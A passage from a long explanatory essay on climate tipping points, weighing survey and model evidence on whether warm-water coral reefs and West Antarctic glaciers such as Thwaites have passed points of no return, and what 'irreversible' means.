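| 2023–2024 (data incomplete) | 8.9% |

Without regrowth between events, these losses would have left 72% of the original coral (0.935 × 0.901 × 0.934 × 0.911). Reefs had about 85% of the reference level in 2024, so regrowth seems to have offset roughly half of the loss. The comparison is crude because the reference period includes the first event, and because cyclones, starfish and pollution also killed corals.

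The clearest case of regrowth followed the third event. Between 2017 and 2019, coral cover rose by 6% relative to its level just after the event, with a credible interval of 2.1 to 10.0%. At that pace, reefs would recover from a typical loss of 8% in about three years, but the pace did not last. Calculating back from the 2024 figures, cover was about 28.3% in 2023, and it has not returned to the reference level since 2010.

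The network also measured seaweed (macroalgae), because a reef that loses its coral can settle into a second stable state in which seaweed fills the space where young corals would grow. *El Niño-driven phase shift to algal dominance* describes such a shift on one Costa Rican island after the 2023–24 El Niño. Worldwide, seaweed cover has risen by about 44% since the reference period, but only to 6.8%. The summary for policymakers of GCRMN's *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* concludes that this level "does not signal irreversible changes to coral reef functioning".

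That is fair evidence against a worldwide takeover by seaweed, but a reef with very little seaweed could still be failing to recover, because other things can keep corals from returning. On the Chagos reefs, rubble and an encrusting sponge did so. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026), a review, also lists debris and cyanobacteria among the things that can replace coral.

### Differences between regions

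The global average combines regions that have moved in opposite directions.

| Region | Change in hard coral cover, 1980–2009 to 2020–2024 |
|---|---|
| ROPME Sea Area (the Gulf between Iran and Arabia, and nearby waters) | −48.7% |
| Caribbean | −43.4% |
| Pacific | −18.3% |
| Australia | −10.9% |
| Brazil | no clear change |
| East Asian Seas | no clear change |
| Eastern Tropical Pacific | no clear change |
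| Red Sea and Gulf of Aden | no clear change |
| South Asia | +16.2% |
| Western Indian Ocean | +43.0% |

The Caribbean comes closest to a region that has tipped. Its average coral cover in 2024 was 7.1%, below the roughly 10% at which Pearce-Kelly and colleagues would begin to call a single reef collapsed. In the Dominican Republic, about 70% of reefs have less than 5% coral cover. The region holds 9.7% of the world's reef area, according to Down To Earth's *Caribbean coral reefs have halved since 1980s as heat, disease intensify*. The decline began in the 1980s, long before warming reached 1.2°C, and both disease and heat drove it. If the Caribbean has tipped, a worldwide temperature threshold explains only part of the decline.

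The two gains are in the Indian Ocean, which also contains the ruined reefs of Chagos. The 43% rise in the Western Indian Ocean shows that badly damaged reefs regrew across a large area during decades of warming. GCRMN notes that both regions with gains were already degraded in the reference period, so the rise does not mean that Western Indian Ocean reefs are in excellent health.

These results weaken the case for a single threshold for all warm-water reefs. GCRMN attributes the variation to local pressures such as pollution, fishing and coastal building, and to local disasters such as cyclones and outbreaks of coral-eating starfish. Reefs under less local pressure resist heat better and recover from it faster, so the warming at which a reef tips probably depends on where it is and how people treat it.

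### What the data cannot show

The fourth bleaching event continued into 2025, when it severely bleached reefs in Western Australia. The survey data don't include that year, so GCRMN expects its 8.9% figure to be an underestimate. James Gilmour, a co-author, told Scimex that the event was the worst on record for Australian corals and that the report does not fully capture it.

The starting point is also uncertain, because early surveys are scarce and many reefs had already deteriorated before anyone surveyed them. Vogt-Vincent puts coral cover in the late twentieth century at about half its historical value. The total loss would be far greater than 9.5% if measured from an undisturbed reef.

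Coral cover also doesn't measure which corals are growing. A reef can regain its old percentage of cover with a few tough species in place of many delicate ones. Tracy Ainsworth, who co-wrote the report, expects some places to regain coral cover but not their original ecosystem.

GCRMN qualifies its statement about the point of no return by saying that reefs can recover "where disturbance intervals allow". Continued warming shortens those intervals. GCRMN's best evidence of global recovery is the rise from 2017 to 2019, when long-term warming was about 1.1°C or less. The rise does not refute a threshold of 1.2°C, because warming had not yet reached that level. The survey does show that most of the world's reefs are still alive, but the scientists who wrote the 2025 coral chapter never claimed otherwise.

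### The 2026 El Niño

The next test is a new El Niño, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) confirmed on 13 July 2026. El Niño is a natural weakening of the winds along the equator, typically every two to seven years, that warms the surface of the tropical Pacific and raises temperatures worldwide. *El Niño is here* (Naish, 2026) reports that forecasters gave this one a 97% chance of lasting into early 2027 and expected it to peak between November and January.

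By December it had broken records. The World Meteorological Organization was forecasting marine heatwaves across the Pacific, according to *Super El Niño could bleach Pacific coral reefs* (Ilanko, 2026). David Obura, who chairs the United Nations' expert panel on biodiversity, called the threat to reefs "terrifying" in *El Niño a 'terrifying' threat to coral reefs* (Jamaica Observer, 2026).

Those are forecasts, and no global count of the damage exists yet. A strong El Niño usually brings a global bleaching event, but local weather also matters. Researchers in Melbourne found that Great Barrier Reef waters heat up most during "doldrums", spells of weak wind and little cloud, because the trade winds normally stir the sea and help it lose heat. Xinhua's *Strong El Nino raises risk of coral bleaching on Great Barrier Reef* (2026) reports their conclusion that El Niño raises the background risk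 and that a long calm on top of it could bring mass bleaching.

The short time between heatwaves may do as much harm as the heat. Manuel González Rivero, lead author of the GCRMN report, said that many reefs hit in 2024 would probably get "little more than a year to begin recovering" before the next heatwave.

### The case that collapse is not inevitable

In July 2026, the reef scientists Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen disputed the 2025 declaration in a short paper, *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*. They accept that climate change gravely threatens reefs, but they regard the status of coral tipping points as uncertain. They object to the confidence of the declaration, which they think damages trust in scientists.

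In an explanation written for Oxford University, Vogt-Vincent starts the argument from degree heating weeks. Climate models show that at 2°C of warming, reefs would experience at least 8 degree heating weeks almost every year by the end of the century. If that much heat stress kills many corals today, and reefs need years to regrow, then having it almost every year should destroy them.

But degree heating weeks measure heat against a fixed historical temperature, so a forecast that uses them in this way assumes that corals will never become more heat-tolerant. If the corals in the earlier example came to tolerate water 1°C warmer, four weeks at 30°C would still count as 8 degree heating weeks on the official scale. Measured from their new limit of 29°C, it would count as 4, which is enough to bleach many of them but usually not enough to kill most.

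Corals have already adapted somewhat to heat. Vogt-Vincent writes that they now survive levels of heat that killed many of them half a century ago, and that experiments suggest they could adapt much further. It is harder to say how fast they can do so.

Vogt-Vincent, Pringle and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropogenic climate change will likely outpace coral range expansion*, built a model called CERES to estimate this. It divides the shallow seas into 87,965 cells and follows four kinds of coral in each, month by month. Two kinds grow fast and two slowly, and in each pair one forms diverse reefs while the other lives in sparser communities. Each population has an average preferred temperature, z, which evolves roughly like this:

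change in z per year ∝ V × ∂g/∂z, plus the effect of larvae arriving from elsewhere

g is the corals' growth rate, so ∂g/∂z is how much faster they would grow if they preferred slightly warmer water. V is the heritable variation in that preference. Without variation the corals cannot adapt, and doubling it doubles the speed of adaptation. Field and laboratory studies suggest a V of around 0.05°C², so corals' heritable preferences typically differ from their population's average by about 0.2°C. In the model, corals die when the water becomes too hot relative to z, so the lethal temperature rises as they adapt.

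The team ran CERES with temperatures from twelve climate models. The table gives the average change from 2010–2019 to the end of the century, with the range across the climate models in brackets. The warming figures come from the Hawaiʻi Institute of Marine Biology's announcement, *UH Supercomputer Study Shows Coral Can't Flee Warming*.

| Warming by 2100 | All corals | Reef corals | Lowest point |
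|---|---|---|---|
| About 2°C | −25% (11–45) | −34% (15–59) | around 2060 |
| About 3°C | −58% (41–71) | −71% (49–86) | by 2080 in most runs |
| Over 4°C | −92% (85–99) | almost total loss (96–100) | near zero by 2100 |

At 2°C, the simulated reefs lose about a third of their coral and begin to recover in the second half of the century. The IPCC projection behind the 2022 threshold estimate had nearly all reefs gone at that temperature. Much of the difference probably comes from allowing corals to evolve in the model.

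CERES projects a worse outcome for corals than the headline of the 2026 paper suggests. In the model, seas everywhere warm faster than corals can adapt, and at 3°C of warming the gap between the water temperature and the temperature corals prefer grows to about 1.5°C. Coral cover in that scenario does not return to today's level until about 2500, and it recovers only because the model holds temperature and acidity steady after 2100. Vogt-Vincent and colleagues write that their long-term predictions "should be viewed with considerable skepticism". Vogt-Vincent also acknowledges that the world is not on track to limit warming to 2°C.

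More important for the dispute over tipping, CERES does not properly represent competition with seaweed, or whether larvae can find a firm surface to settle on. These are among the feedbacks that can keep a damaged reef from recovering, as happened in Chagos. A model without them will tend to show reefs recovering once corals have adapted, so its recoveries are weak evidence that real reefs have no tipping point. CERES also underestimated a past decline in coral cover, producing a fall of 2.0 percentage points between 2005–2009 and 2015–2019, compared with 3.2 in GCRMN's earlier data.

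### Why others expect less of adaptation

The strongest argument for pessimism is that reefs in many regions now have less time between major disturbances, which used to come about once a decade and now come every four to six years. GCRMN simulated the rest of the century with different gaps between global bleaching events and found that coral cover keeps falling if these events come more than once every ten years.

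Suppose, for example, that each event kills 8% of the coral and full regrowth takes ten years at a steady rate. If events come every ten years, cover recovers fully between them. If they come every five years, only half of each loss grows back, so each cycle leaves cover 4% lower. After ten cycles, or fifty years, about two-thirds of the original cover is left (0.96¹⁰), even though no single event was worse than those the reefs had already survived.

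This decline does not sustain itself, because it would stop if heatwaves became rarer. In that respect it resembles the shrinking of Arctic summer sea ice more than a tipping point. It could still lead to a tipping point if coral cover fell so low that too few adults remained to supply larvae. The distinction is little comfort to people who depend on reefs unless the warming reverses or the corals adapt.

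The intervals may already be shorter than the calculation assumes. Between 2019 and 2025, more than a quarter of the world's reef area experienced heat stress of at least 4 degree heating weeks four or more times. Derek Manzello, coordinator of NOAA's Coral Reef Watch, said in an agency statement quoted by Down To Earth that reefs will now bleach almost every year, so it is becoming hard to tell when one global event ends and the next begins.

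Several studies suggest that adaptation will not keep pace with warming. *Climate change drives trait-shifts in coral reef communities* (2019) estimated that to keep about 15% of their current cover at 2°C of warming, corals would have to adapt by 0.1 to 0.15°C per decade, which the researchers called "unprecedented and unlikely". *Global coral genomic vulnerability explains recent reef losses* (2025) mapped where *Acropora* corals probably carry gene variants that help them in the heat. Many reefs lack these variants, and the study links their absence to recent losses. The finding also means that useful variants exist for selection to spread.

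Corals in the Gulf have adapted to some of the hottest reef waters in the world. *The Arabian Seas* (2026), a review, describes how these reefs have survived bleaching but changed in the process. Slow-growing, tolerant corals replace the branching ones, which leaves a flatter reef with fewer kinds of life. According to the review, extreme heat could become annual there by mid-century and exceed even these corals' limits. GCRMN's figures suggest that the decline has already started, because the region that contains the Gulf has lost nearly half its coral cover, more than any other region.

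For the western Atlantic, *Coral cover and species responses to heat exposure* (2025) projects future coral loss from its observed relationship with degree heating weeks. Under very high emissions, it projects that coral will disappear from the Dry Tortugas, off Florida, by about 2050, from Puerto Rico by 2060 and from the Florida Keys by 2090. Under moderate emissions, the first two losses come roughly a decade later, and the Keys keep some coral beyond 2100. The method assumes that heat will keep killing corals at the same rate. Vogt-Vincent disputes this assumption but also considers the outlook worse in the Atlantic than in the Indian and Pacific Oceans.

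Living corals could also survive on reefs that are wearing away. Waves and animals that bore into the limestone constantly erode a reef, which lasts only if corals and other organisms add new limestone at least as fast. Carbon dioxide makes this harder by acidifying the water. *Progressive changes in coral reef communities with increasing ocean acidification* (2025) compared reefs along a natural gradient of acidity. As carbon dioxide increased along the gradient, soft seaweeds, sponges and boulder-shaped corals increasingly replaced the diverse reef builders, and the reefs became less complex.

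Vogt-Vincent accepts that climate change will severely impair reef building, which CERES does not model. So the two camps could agree that corals will persist across much of the tropics while many reefs stop growing, and still disagree about whether that counts as keeping reefs "at any meaningful scale".

### Observations that would tell the views apart

CERES projects that reefs will decline until about 2060 even at 2°C of warming, so both sides expect losses over the next decade. Another fall in global coral cover would therefore do little to settle the disagreement. A drop of a third by 2035 would be more informative, because it would be much faster than CERES predicts at that level of warming.

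A more useful measure would be the share of corals that die from a given amount of heat. The 2026–27 El Niño will probably expose some reefs to about as many degree heating weeks as the last event did. If the same species on the same reefs die at a lower rate this time, they may be adapting. Surveyors would have to track each species separately, because overall mortality also falls when the most sensitive corals are already dead.

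The effect of adaptation could be hard to detect within a decade. If corals adapt by 0.1 to 0.15°C in that time, an eight-week heatwave at 1°C above their old limit would expose them to the equivalent of 6.8 to 7.2 degree heating weeks instead of 8. Variation between reefs could easily hide that difference. Ainsworth thinks it is too early to say whether any reefs are adapting better than others, because severe, repeated disturbance began only a little over ten years ago.

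The most direct test of tipping is whether reefs recover when they escape severe heat for five or more years. If they regrow as they did after 2017, even with warming now at 1.4°C or above, reefs in general have not passed a threshold beyond which decline sustains itself. If larvae in many regions fail to arrive or settle even in years without severe heat, the 2025 declaration will look right. Monitoring programmes would need to count young corals and measure whether the reef's limestone is growing, as well as recording coral cover. South Asia and the Western Indian Ocean deserve particular attention, because a reversal of their gains would remove the best regional evidence of recovery.

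Even this test is slow, because a reef that loses its coral in 2027 would not meet the ten-year standard for collapse until 2037. By then, warming will probably have passed 1.5°C and the reef may have bleached several more times. Observers would find it hard to tell whether the reef had lost the ability to recover or had never had the chance.

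## Ice sheets and the claim that collapse is already committed

In May 2014, eleven years before the coral declaration, Eric Rignot of the University of California, Irvine, said that the glaciers flowing into West Antarctica's Amundsen Sea "have passed the point of no return". The American Geophysical Union quoted him in its press release *New study indicates loss of West Antarctic glaciers appears unstoppable* (2014). Those glaciers hold enough ice to raise global sea level by 1.2 metres, though losing that ice would take centuries.

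Statements like Rignot's often conflate three claims: that the glaciers are retreating, that their retreat is already unstable and would continue even if the ocean returned to its earlier state, and that today's climate, if it lasted long enough, would eventually make the retreat unstable. Satellite measurements leave no doubt about the first. The best tests so far suggest that the retreat is not yet unstable, but in most simulations today's climate would eventually make it so.

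### How an ice sheet becomes unstable

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet sits on rock below sea level. Toward the ocean, the ice thins until it starts to float, at a boundary called the grounding line. Ice floats when it is thinner than about 1.12 times the water depth, where 1.12 is the density of seawater divided by that of ice. The grounding line of Thwaites Glacier, one of the two largest in the region, lies on a sill about 600 m below sea level, where ice thinner than about 670 m floats. About 60 to 80 km inland, the bed drops to more than 1,200 m below sea level, and the ice at a grounding line there would be over 1,340 m thick.

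Thick ice flows into the sea much faster than thin ice. The mathematician Christian Schoof showed in 2007 that, for an idealised ice sheet with standard assumptions about sliding, the flow across each metre of grounding line grows as

q ∝ h^4.75

where h is the thickness of the ice at the grounding line. Doubling the thickness multiplies the flow by 27. On a bed that deepens inland, this can start a feedback:

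1. Warm water thins the floating ice, and the grounding line retreats a little.
2. The new grounding line is in deeper water, where the ice is thicker.
3. Thicker ice flows out faster, and the snow falling upstream no longer replaces it.
4. The glacier thins, more of it lifts off the bed, and the grounding line retreats again.

On Thwaites's average slope, a retreat of about 12 km would take the grounding line from 600 m to 700 m below sea level. By Schoof's formula, the outflow would roughly double (1.167^4.75 = 2.08), while the area that collects snow would hardly shrink. On a bed that rises inland, retreat reduces the outflow, so a small retreat corrects itself. Glaciologists call runaway retreat on a bed that deepens inland marine ice sheet instability. Like the one-line model, it shows hysteresis.

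The simple formula omits buttressing, which slows real glaciers. The floating part of a glacier, its ice shelf, often squeezes between the walls of a bay or catches on high points of the sea bed, and so pushes back against the ice behind it. In a fuller version of Schoof's formula, a shelf that halves the stretching force at the grounding line cuts the flow by almost 80%, more than enough to cancel the doubling in the example. A grounding line can therefore be stable even on a bed that deepens inland, so a map of the bed is not enough to prove that a glacier is unstable. A slightly warmer ocean can also speed up a glacier hundreds of kilometres long, because the water only has to thin the shelf to weaken the buttressing.

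### The two papers of May 2014

In *Widespread, rapid grounding line retreat of Pine Island, Thwaites, Smith, and Kohler glaciers*, Rignot, Mouginot and colleagues (2014) used satellite radar to locate the grounding lines. Only floating ice rises and falls with the tide, so the inland limit of that movement marks the grounding line. Between 1992 and 2011, the grounding lines retreated 31 km at the centre of Pine Island Glacier, 14 km along the fastest-flowing part of Thwaites, and about 35 km on Smith and Kohler glaciers.

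The team also mapped the bed more accurately. Radar measurements of ice thickness have gaps, which they filled using the speed of the ice and the rule that ice flowing into an area must either flow out or change the thickness there. Near Pine Island's old grounding line, the bed was 150 to 350 m deeper than the standard map showed, apparently because earlier analysts had mistaken the tops of water-filled crevasses for rock. Inland of the 2011 grounding lines, the team found no hill big enough to stop the retreat. They concluded that this part of West Antarctica "is undergoing a marine ice sheet instability".

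They measured the retreat but inferred the instability from the shape of the bed and the theory that glaciers on such beds are unstable unless buttressing increases. They had good reason to doubt that buttressing would increase, because the area of ice resting on one high point of the sea bed that braces the eastern shelf of Thwaites had fallen from 64 to 31 square kilometres. But they did not test what the glaciers would do if the ocean cooled. They also noticed that Pine Island and Smith/Kohler had come off their beds at almost the same time, which suggested a common cause such as warmer water. That fits a retreat driven by the ocean at least as well as a self-sustaining one.

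Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Favier, Durand and colleagues (2014) stated theirs in the title of a February paper, *Retreat of Pine Island Glacier controlled by marine ice-sheet instability*. In the second of the May papers, *Marine Ice Sheet Collapse Potentially Under Way for the Thwaites Glacier Basin*, Joughin, Smith and Medley (2014) simulated Thwaites from 1996 onward under different rates of melting beneath its ice shelf. A melt setting of 1 matched estimates for the early 1990s. The model could not simulate the final, chaotic stage, so they defined the start of rapid collapse as the point when Thwaites alone added more than 1 mm a year to sea level.

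| Melt setting | Years until rapid collapse starts | Same, if the shelf's edges weaken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 1 | 870 | 573 |
| 2 | 460 | 342 |
| 3 | 343 | 253 |
| 4 | 292 | 212 |

Ice loss observed up to 2013 fell between the results for settings 3 and 4, so the team thought collapse was closer to a few centuries away than a thousand years.

They also tested changes that might save the glacier. Raising snowfall by 20% over a century delayed the large losses by just under a decade at the highest melt setting. In other runs, they kept melting high for 100 years and then cut it to setting 1. The loss slowed, but after 250 years it was still well above the loss in a run kept at setting 1 throughout. When they stopped the simulated glacier from speeding up in response to melting, quadrupling the melt made little difference to the grounding line. So most of the simulated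 retreat came from the glacier's own faster flow, as the theory predicts.

The result for setting 1 may be the most striking, because it means that even melting at the rate of the early 1990s would eventually destroy the glacier. The glacier survived the full thousand years only at half that rate. Joughin and colleagues therefore made their conclusion conditional. They found it hard to foresee Thwaites stabilising unless melting fell well below present levels, wrote that collapse "may be inevitable", and warned that their runs were not projections of future sea level.

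### What the press releases changed

The American Geophysical Union release added the phrase "point of no return", which does not appear in Rignot's paper, along with Rignot's statements that the collapse "appears to be unstoppable" and its end "inevitable". The release also simplified the terrain, describing every glacier bed as sloping downward inland and five of the six glaciers as having no upstream obstacle to slow their retreat. The paper mentions a western branch of Kohler where the bed rises inland, and two or three ridges under Thwaites, a few hundred metres high, that might temporarily slow the retreat.

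The University of Washington release on the Thwaites simulations dropped "potentially" and said the collapse "appears to have already begun". It was otherwise careful, giving the full range of 200 to more than 1,000 years and explaining that "collapse" here does not mean anything sudden. NASA (2014) was less careful in its summary of both papers. It reported that both had found an "irreversible decline" and that Thwaites could collapse in as little as 100 to 200 years, although rapid collapse did not start before year 212 in any of the simulations.

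Two days after the announcement, Joughin told the website Carbon Brief, "Definitively unstoppable no; likely unstoppable yes" (Pidcock 2014, *Some key questions answered on the news West Antarctic glaciers are collapsing*). Hamish Pritchard of the British Antarctic Survey thought that both papers fell "frustratingly just short of being definitive". He defined an unstoppable retreat as one that continues whatever happens to the forcing. Neither paper had shown this, because Rignot and colleagues had not varied the forcing and the results of the Thwaites simulations depended heavily on it.

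### Is the retreat unstable now?

*The stability of present-day Antarctic grounding lines* (Hill, Urruty and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of this for all of Antarctica. It used three ice-sheet models run by separate teams. The reasoning is that if something temporarily pushes a glacier's grounding line slightly inland, the line should return afterward if the glacier is stable and keep retreating if it is unstable.

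The teams started with simulated glaciers that closely matched today's and increased melting under the ice shelves for 20 years, by up to the amount that 5°C of extra ocean warming would cause. They then removed the extra melting and continued the simulations, some for 500 years. In two of the models, the largest increase destroyed Pine Island's ice shelf and drove the grounding line back several kilometres, but the shelf later regrew and the line returned. Thwaites also recovered, even in a model where its shelf had thinned drastically. No Antarctic grounding line showed self-sustaining retreat in any of the three models. Hill and colleagues concluded that instability is not causing the present retreat, which contradicts both Rignot's paper and Favier's.

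The stability test strictly applies only to a glacier in a steady state, and the real Amundsen glaciers are losing ice. Two of the teams therefore adjusted snowfall and melting until their modelled glaciers held steady, and the adjustments had to be largest in the region under dispute. They assumed that this did not move the threshold. The third model needed no such adjustment and produced the same result, as did extra runs with little or no adjustment, so the result probably doesn't depend on that assumption. I'm more worried by what all three models left out. They did not let the front of the ice shelf break up realistically or include the damage that weakens its edges, and they kept the climate steady, so random fluctuations could not cause tipping.

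A glacier in a stable position today may still have tipped in the past. In *Recent irreversible retreat phase of Pine Island Glacier* (2024), Brad Reed and others simulated the glacier's retreat from a sea-bed ridge in the twentieth century and found that a return to cooler conditions would not have reversed it. An ice sheet may have several thresholds, one for each stretch of deepening bed, in which case it is not very useful to ask whether the whole ice sheet has tipped. Earlier work cited by Hill and colleagues found three thresholds further inland for Pine Island alone.

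### Is collapse committed under today's climate?

In the second part of *The stability of present-day Antarctic grounding lines*, Reese, Garbe and colleagues (2023) simulated 15 versions of the ice sheet from 1850 to 2015 and then held the climate constant for 10,000 years. Thwaites collapsed in every version, and Pine Island retreated at least partly in 12 of them. The ice sheet as a whole lost enough ice to raise sea level by 2.7 to 3.5 metres, though some of that came from regions where the ice was already thinning in the model but is steady in satellite observations.

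To find out when the collapse became irreversible, the team returned the simulated climate to 1850 conditions at different times. When they did this after 300 years of present-day climate, all 15 versions recovered or at least stopped retreating. After 500 years, three kept retreating, and after 1,000 years a fourth did too, but the other eleven could still be saved. In these simulations, present-day climate eventually destroys Thwaites, but for at least three centuries, cooling would still prevent the collapse.

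Reese and colleagues call this "committed tipping" and describe a glacier in this condition as "not tipped yet", which corresponds to the grace period in the one-line model. In their usage, a committed collapse can still be avoided, though most readers would take "committed" to mean that it can't.

Their estimate of 300 years may be too long. Eight of the 15 model versions lost no ice between 1992 and 2015, while the real ice sheet was losing it steadily, and the version with the largest loss lost only about a fifth of the observed amount. That version was also one of the three with the earliest irreversible retreat. On the other hand, the model omitted the slow rise of the bedrock as the weight of ice comes off it, which makes the water shallower and can halt a grounding line. The team assumed that the ice sheet was in balance in 1850 and discarded 15 initial versions that collapsed even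 in the pre-industrial climate, so this method could not show whether the real glaciers were already committed to collapse before 1850.

Van den Akker, Lipscomb and colleagues (2025) dealt with the first of these problems in *Present-day mass loss rates are a precursor for West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse* by tuning their model to reproduce the thinning that satellites observe. They then held the ocean at its present temperature, and Thwaites and Pine Island still collapsed in every run. The grounding lines retreated slowly for several centuries, and then about 200 years of rapid loss raised the sea by around 3 mm a year, more than three times the fastest rate in the 2023 simulations.

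A modelling study published in *Communications Earth & Environment* in June 2025 placed the tipping threshold for the West Antarctic Ice Sheet at 0 to 0.25°C of ocean warming above today's level, according to Space Daily's *Scientists say the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could collapse* (2026). Because the range starts at zero, the ocean may already be warm enough to exceed the threshold, but that would not prove that the ice sheet has tipped.

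### An ocean that will keep warming

Simulations that hold the climate constant are useful, but the climate is unlikely to stay constant. In *Unavoidable future increase in West Antarctic ice-shelf melting over the twenty-first century* (2023), Kaitlin Naughten and two colleagues simulated the Amundsen Sea under several emissions scenarios. They found that the water will probably warm about three times as fast this century as it did in the last, and that the ice shelves will melt faster, including where they buttress the ice sheet most. After allowing for natural variability, they found no significant difference between moderate emissions and the most ambitious target of the Paris Agreement.

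In the 2023 simulations, Thwaites can still be saved if the ocean cools, but Naughten's results suggest that cutting emissions will not cool it this century. The 300-year delay before irreversible retreat also assumes that the ocean stays as it is. If it warms, the retreat could start sooner. How much sooner is unclear, since Naughten and colleagues simulated the ocean only to 2100 and did not model the ice sheet's response. Emissions cuts would still affect the ocean after 2100 and the rate of ice loss.

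Measurements at the glaciers show that the link between warm water and retreat is complicated. Peter Davis and colleagues drilled through the eastern ice shelf of Thwaites and reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the water near the grounding line was well above freezing. The ice was melting slowly, though, because a calm, fresher layer kept most of the heat away from it. The glacier had still retreated fast there, so modest melting may be enough to cause rapid retreat. The standard formula overestimated the melt rate, which is a reason to distrust the timing in any simulation that treats melting simply, as most of these do.

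Satellites have also shown that the grounding line shifts with the tide. *Rapid glacier retreat rates observed in West Antarctica*, a study of the Pope, Smith and Kohler glaciers since 2014, found that it moves back and forth by kilometres, but still found sustained retreat after correcting for this. Where the tide lifts the ice, seawater can get underneath and melt ice that older models treated as safely grounded.

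In October, UC Irvine (2026) announced a model, built with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, that includes this larger area of contact between ice and warm seawater. It projects that even without further warming, Thwaites will add up to 30 mm to sea level by 2100, twice the previous estimates. That is about 0.4 mm a year, compared with less than 0.25 mm in the 2014 simulations. NASA (2026) described the same result more cautiously, saying the contribution was as much as twice current projections "in some model simulations".

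The new figure is bad news for coasts, but a larger loss by 2100 does not show whether the loss would stop if the water cooled. Headlines went further. The Energy Mix's *Thwaites Is a Runaway Climate Disaster* (2026) used "runaway", which normally means self-sustaining change. Euronews' *The Doomsday Glacier is 'committed' to melting. Can we stop it?* (2026) reported that Thwaites will keep melting even if the oceans cool. This is a stronger claim than commitment in the 2023 paper, which assumes the ocean stays as warm as it is now. The two can both be true, because a glacier out of balance keeps losing ice for some time after the water cools. Thwaites did so in a 2014 simulation when Joughin's team reduced the melting after a century. That continued loss becomes a collapse only if the glacier never settles at a new stable position.

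### Which claim the evidence supports

| Claim | How to test it | Result for Thwaites and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| They are retreating | Map the grounding lines repeatedly | Yes: roughly 10 to 35 km between 1992 and 2011 (Rignot and colleagues), and the retreat has continued |
| The retreat is unstable now | Push the grounding line inland, stop pushing, and see whether it returns | Probably not: it returned or stopped in three models (Hill and colleagues) |
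| Collapse is committed under today's climate | Hold the climate constant for centuries or millennia | Probably yes for Thwaites, in every run of two model studies (Reese and colleagues; van den Akker and colleagues) |

Continued ocean melting can make a glacier retreat even if the glacier is stable. A glacier can also be committed to collapse while still stable in its present position, because the retreat has not yet reached the part of the bed where the feedback would drive it. This seems to be true of Thwaites, whose grounding line was still on the shallow sill in 2014, tens of kilometres from the deep basin further inland.

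Rignot's "point of no return" required the retreat to be unstable already, or some other reason why no future cooling could stop it. The later tests count against instability, and nobody has shown another reason. Joughin's "likely unstoppable" has held up better, provided it means unstoppable in an ocean as warm as today's. However, the models share many assumptions about melting and sliding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and "every run" does not mean a probability of 100%.

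### Greenland

The main danger in Greenland is that melting lowers the surface of the ice sheet into warmer air, which speeds up melting. Greenland is losing ice now and is already committed to losing more. Jason Box and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the ice sheet would have to lose about 3.3% of its ice to reach balance with the climate of 2000 to 2019, which would raise the sea by at least 27 cm. This loss doesn't involve a tipping point, because the ice sheet would settle at a slightly smaller size. Committed sea-level rise therefore does not by itself show that an ice sheet has tipped.

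Estimates of the warming threshold for losing most of the ice have diverged. The 2022 review's estimate was 1.5°C, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C. In 2023, Nils Bochow and colleagues used two ice-sheet models and estimated 1.7 to 2.3°C. Michele Petrini and colleagues estimated 3.4°C, above the review's range, in *A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt* (2025).

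Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tipping. In Petrini's simulations, Greenland kept about half its ice at 3.2°C and almost none at 3.4°C. Between those temperatures, the effect of the sinking surface came to outweigh that of the rising bedrock beneath it. But losing half of Greenland's ice would raise the sea by more than three metres, so the world could stay below this threshold and still lose its coastal cities. All three central estimates are above today's warming of about 1.4°C.

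### The 2025 report on ice

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* is much more tentative about ice than about coral. Lenton and colleagues write only that parts of the polar ice sheets "may also have crossed" their tipping points, and their central estimates for both Greenland and West Antarctica are around 1.5°C of warming.

The triangular distribution used earlier for reefs can also be applied to the 2022 ranges for ice sheets. It gives a rough chance that 1.4°C is above the threshold of 16% for West Antarctica (0.4² / (2.0 × 0.5)) and 23% for Greenland (0.6² / (2.2 × 0.7)), compared with 93% for coral using the 2025 range. These estimates justify saying that 1.4°C "may" be above the ice sheets' thresholds.

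The simulations of Thwaites suggest that the threshold for this part of the ice sheet is below the central estimate of 1.5°C. The "present-day" climate that Reese and colleagues held constant was roughly that of 1995 to 2014, when the world was only about 0.85°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, and the glacier collapsed every time. If that is right, the forcing passed the threshold for Thwaites years before anyone declared it. But global temperature is a poor predictor of conditions in the Amundsen Sea, where winds and currents control how much warm deep water reaches the ice. The simulations also left out bedrock rise, which could have kept some of the simulated glaciers in place. Reese and colleagues claim only that future irreversible retreat under the current climate "cannot be excluded".

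"May also have crossed" is therefore a fair summary if crossing means that the climate is now warm enough to eventually destroy part of the ice sheet, though it slightly understates the case for Thwaites. If crossing means that the retreat would continue in a colder ocean, the phrase is too strong for the glaciers that Hill's teams tested. The report's readers cannot tell from the phrase which meaning is intended.

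## What irreversible means, and when a threshold can be passed and recrossed

In the simulations of Thwaites Glacier, the ice collapses if the ocean stays as warm as it is now, but survives if the ocean cools within about three centuries. Two scientists could accept these results and still disagree about whether to call the collapse irreversible.

The IPCC has defined "irreversible" in two ways that can classify the same change differently. In its older glossaries, a changed state is irreversible if natural processes would take much longer to undo the change than the change itself took. By that standard, a reef that dies in two months and regrows in ten years has changed irreversibly, because recovery takes sixty times as long as the damage. An ice sheet that melts over 10,000 years and regrows over the next 10,000 has changed reversibly. The Sixth Assessment Report instead compares the recovery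 time with whatever timescale is of interest. If that timescale is a century, the reef's change is reversible and the ice sheet's is irreversible.

Both definitions consider only natural recovery, and neither specifies the temperature during it. People therefore use "irreversible" for at least three different claims:

1. The system will not recover while the forcing stays high.
2. The system will not recover even if the forcing returns to its old level.
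3. The system will not recover by any available means.

In the one-line model, hysteresis makes the first two claims true of a system that has tipped. The third is false, because the system can be returned to its old state either by lowering a below −0.385 or by leaving a at 0 and pushing x from 1 to below 0.

A system's failure to recover while the climate stays warm is poor evidence that it has tipped. Arctic summer sea ice, which probably has no tipping point, would not grow back in a permanently warmer Arctic either. Failure to recover after the climate cools is better evidence, though the system may just be recovering slowly.

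What counts as "available" depends on technology and money. The IPCC glossary *Annex I* (2023) defines a limit to adaptation as "soft" when options may exist but are not currently available, and "hard" when no action would work. The same distinction is useful for recovery.

### Lost species, ice sheets and reefs

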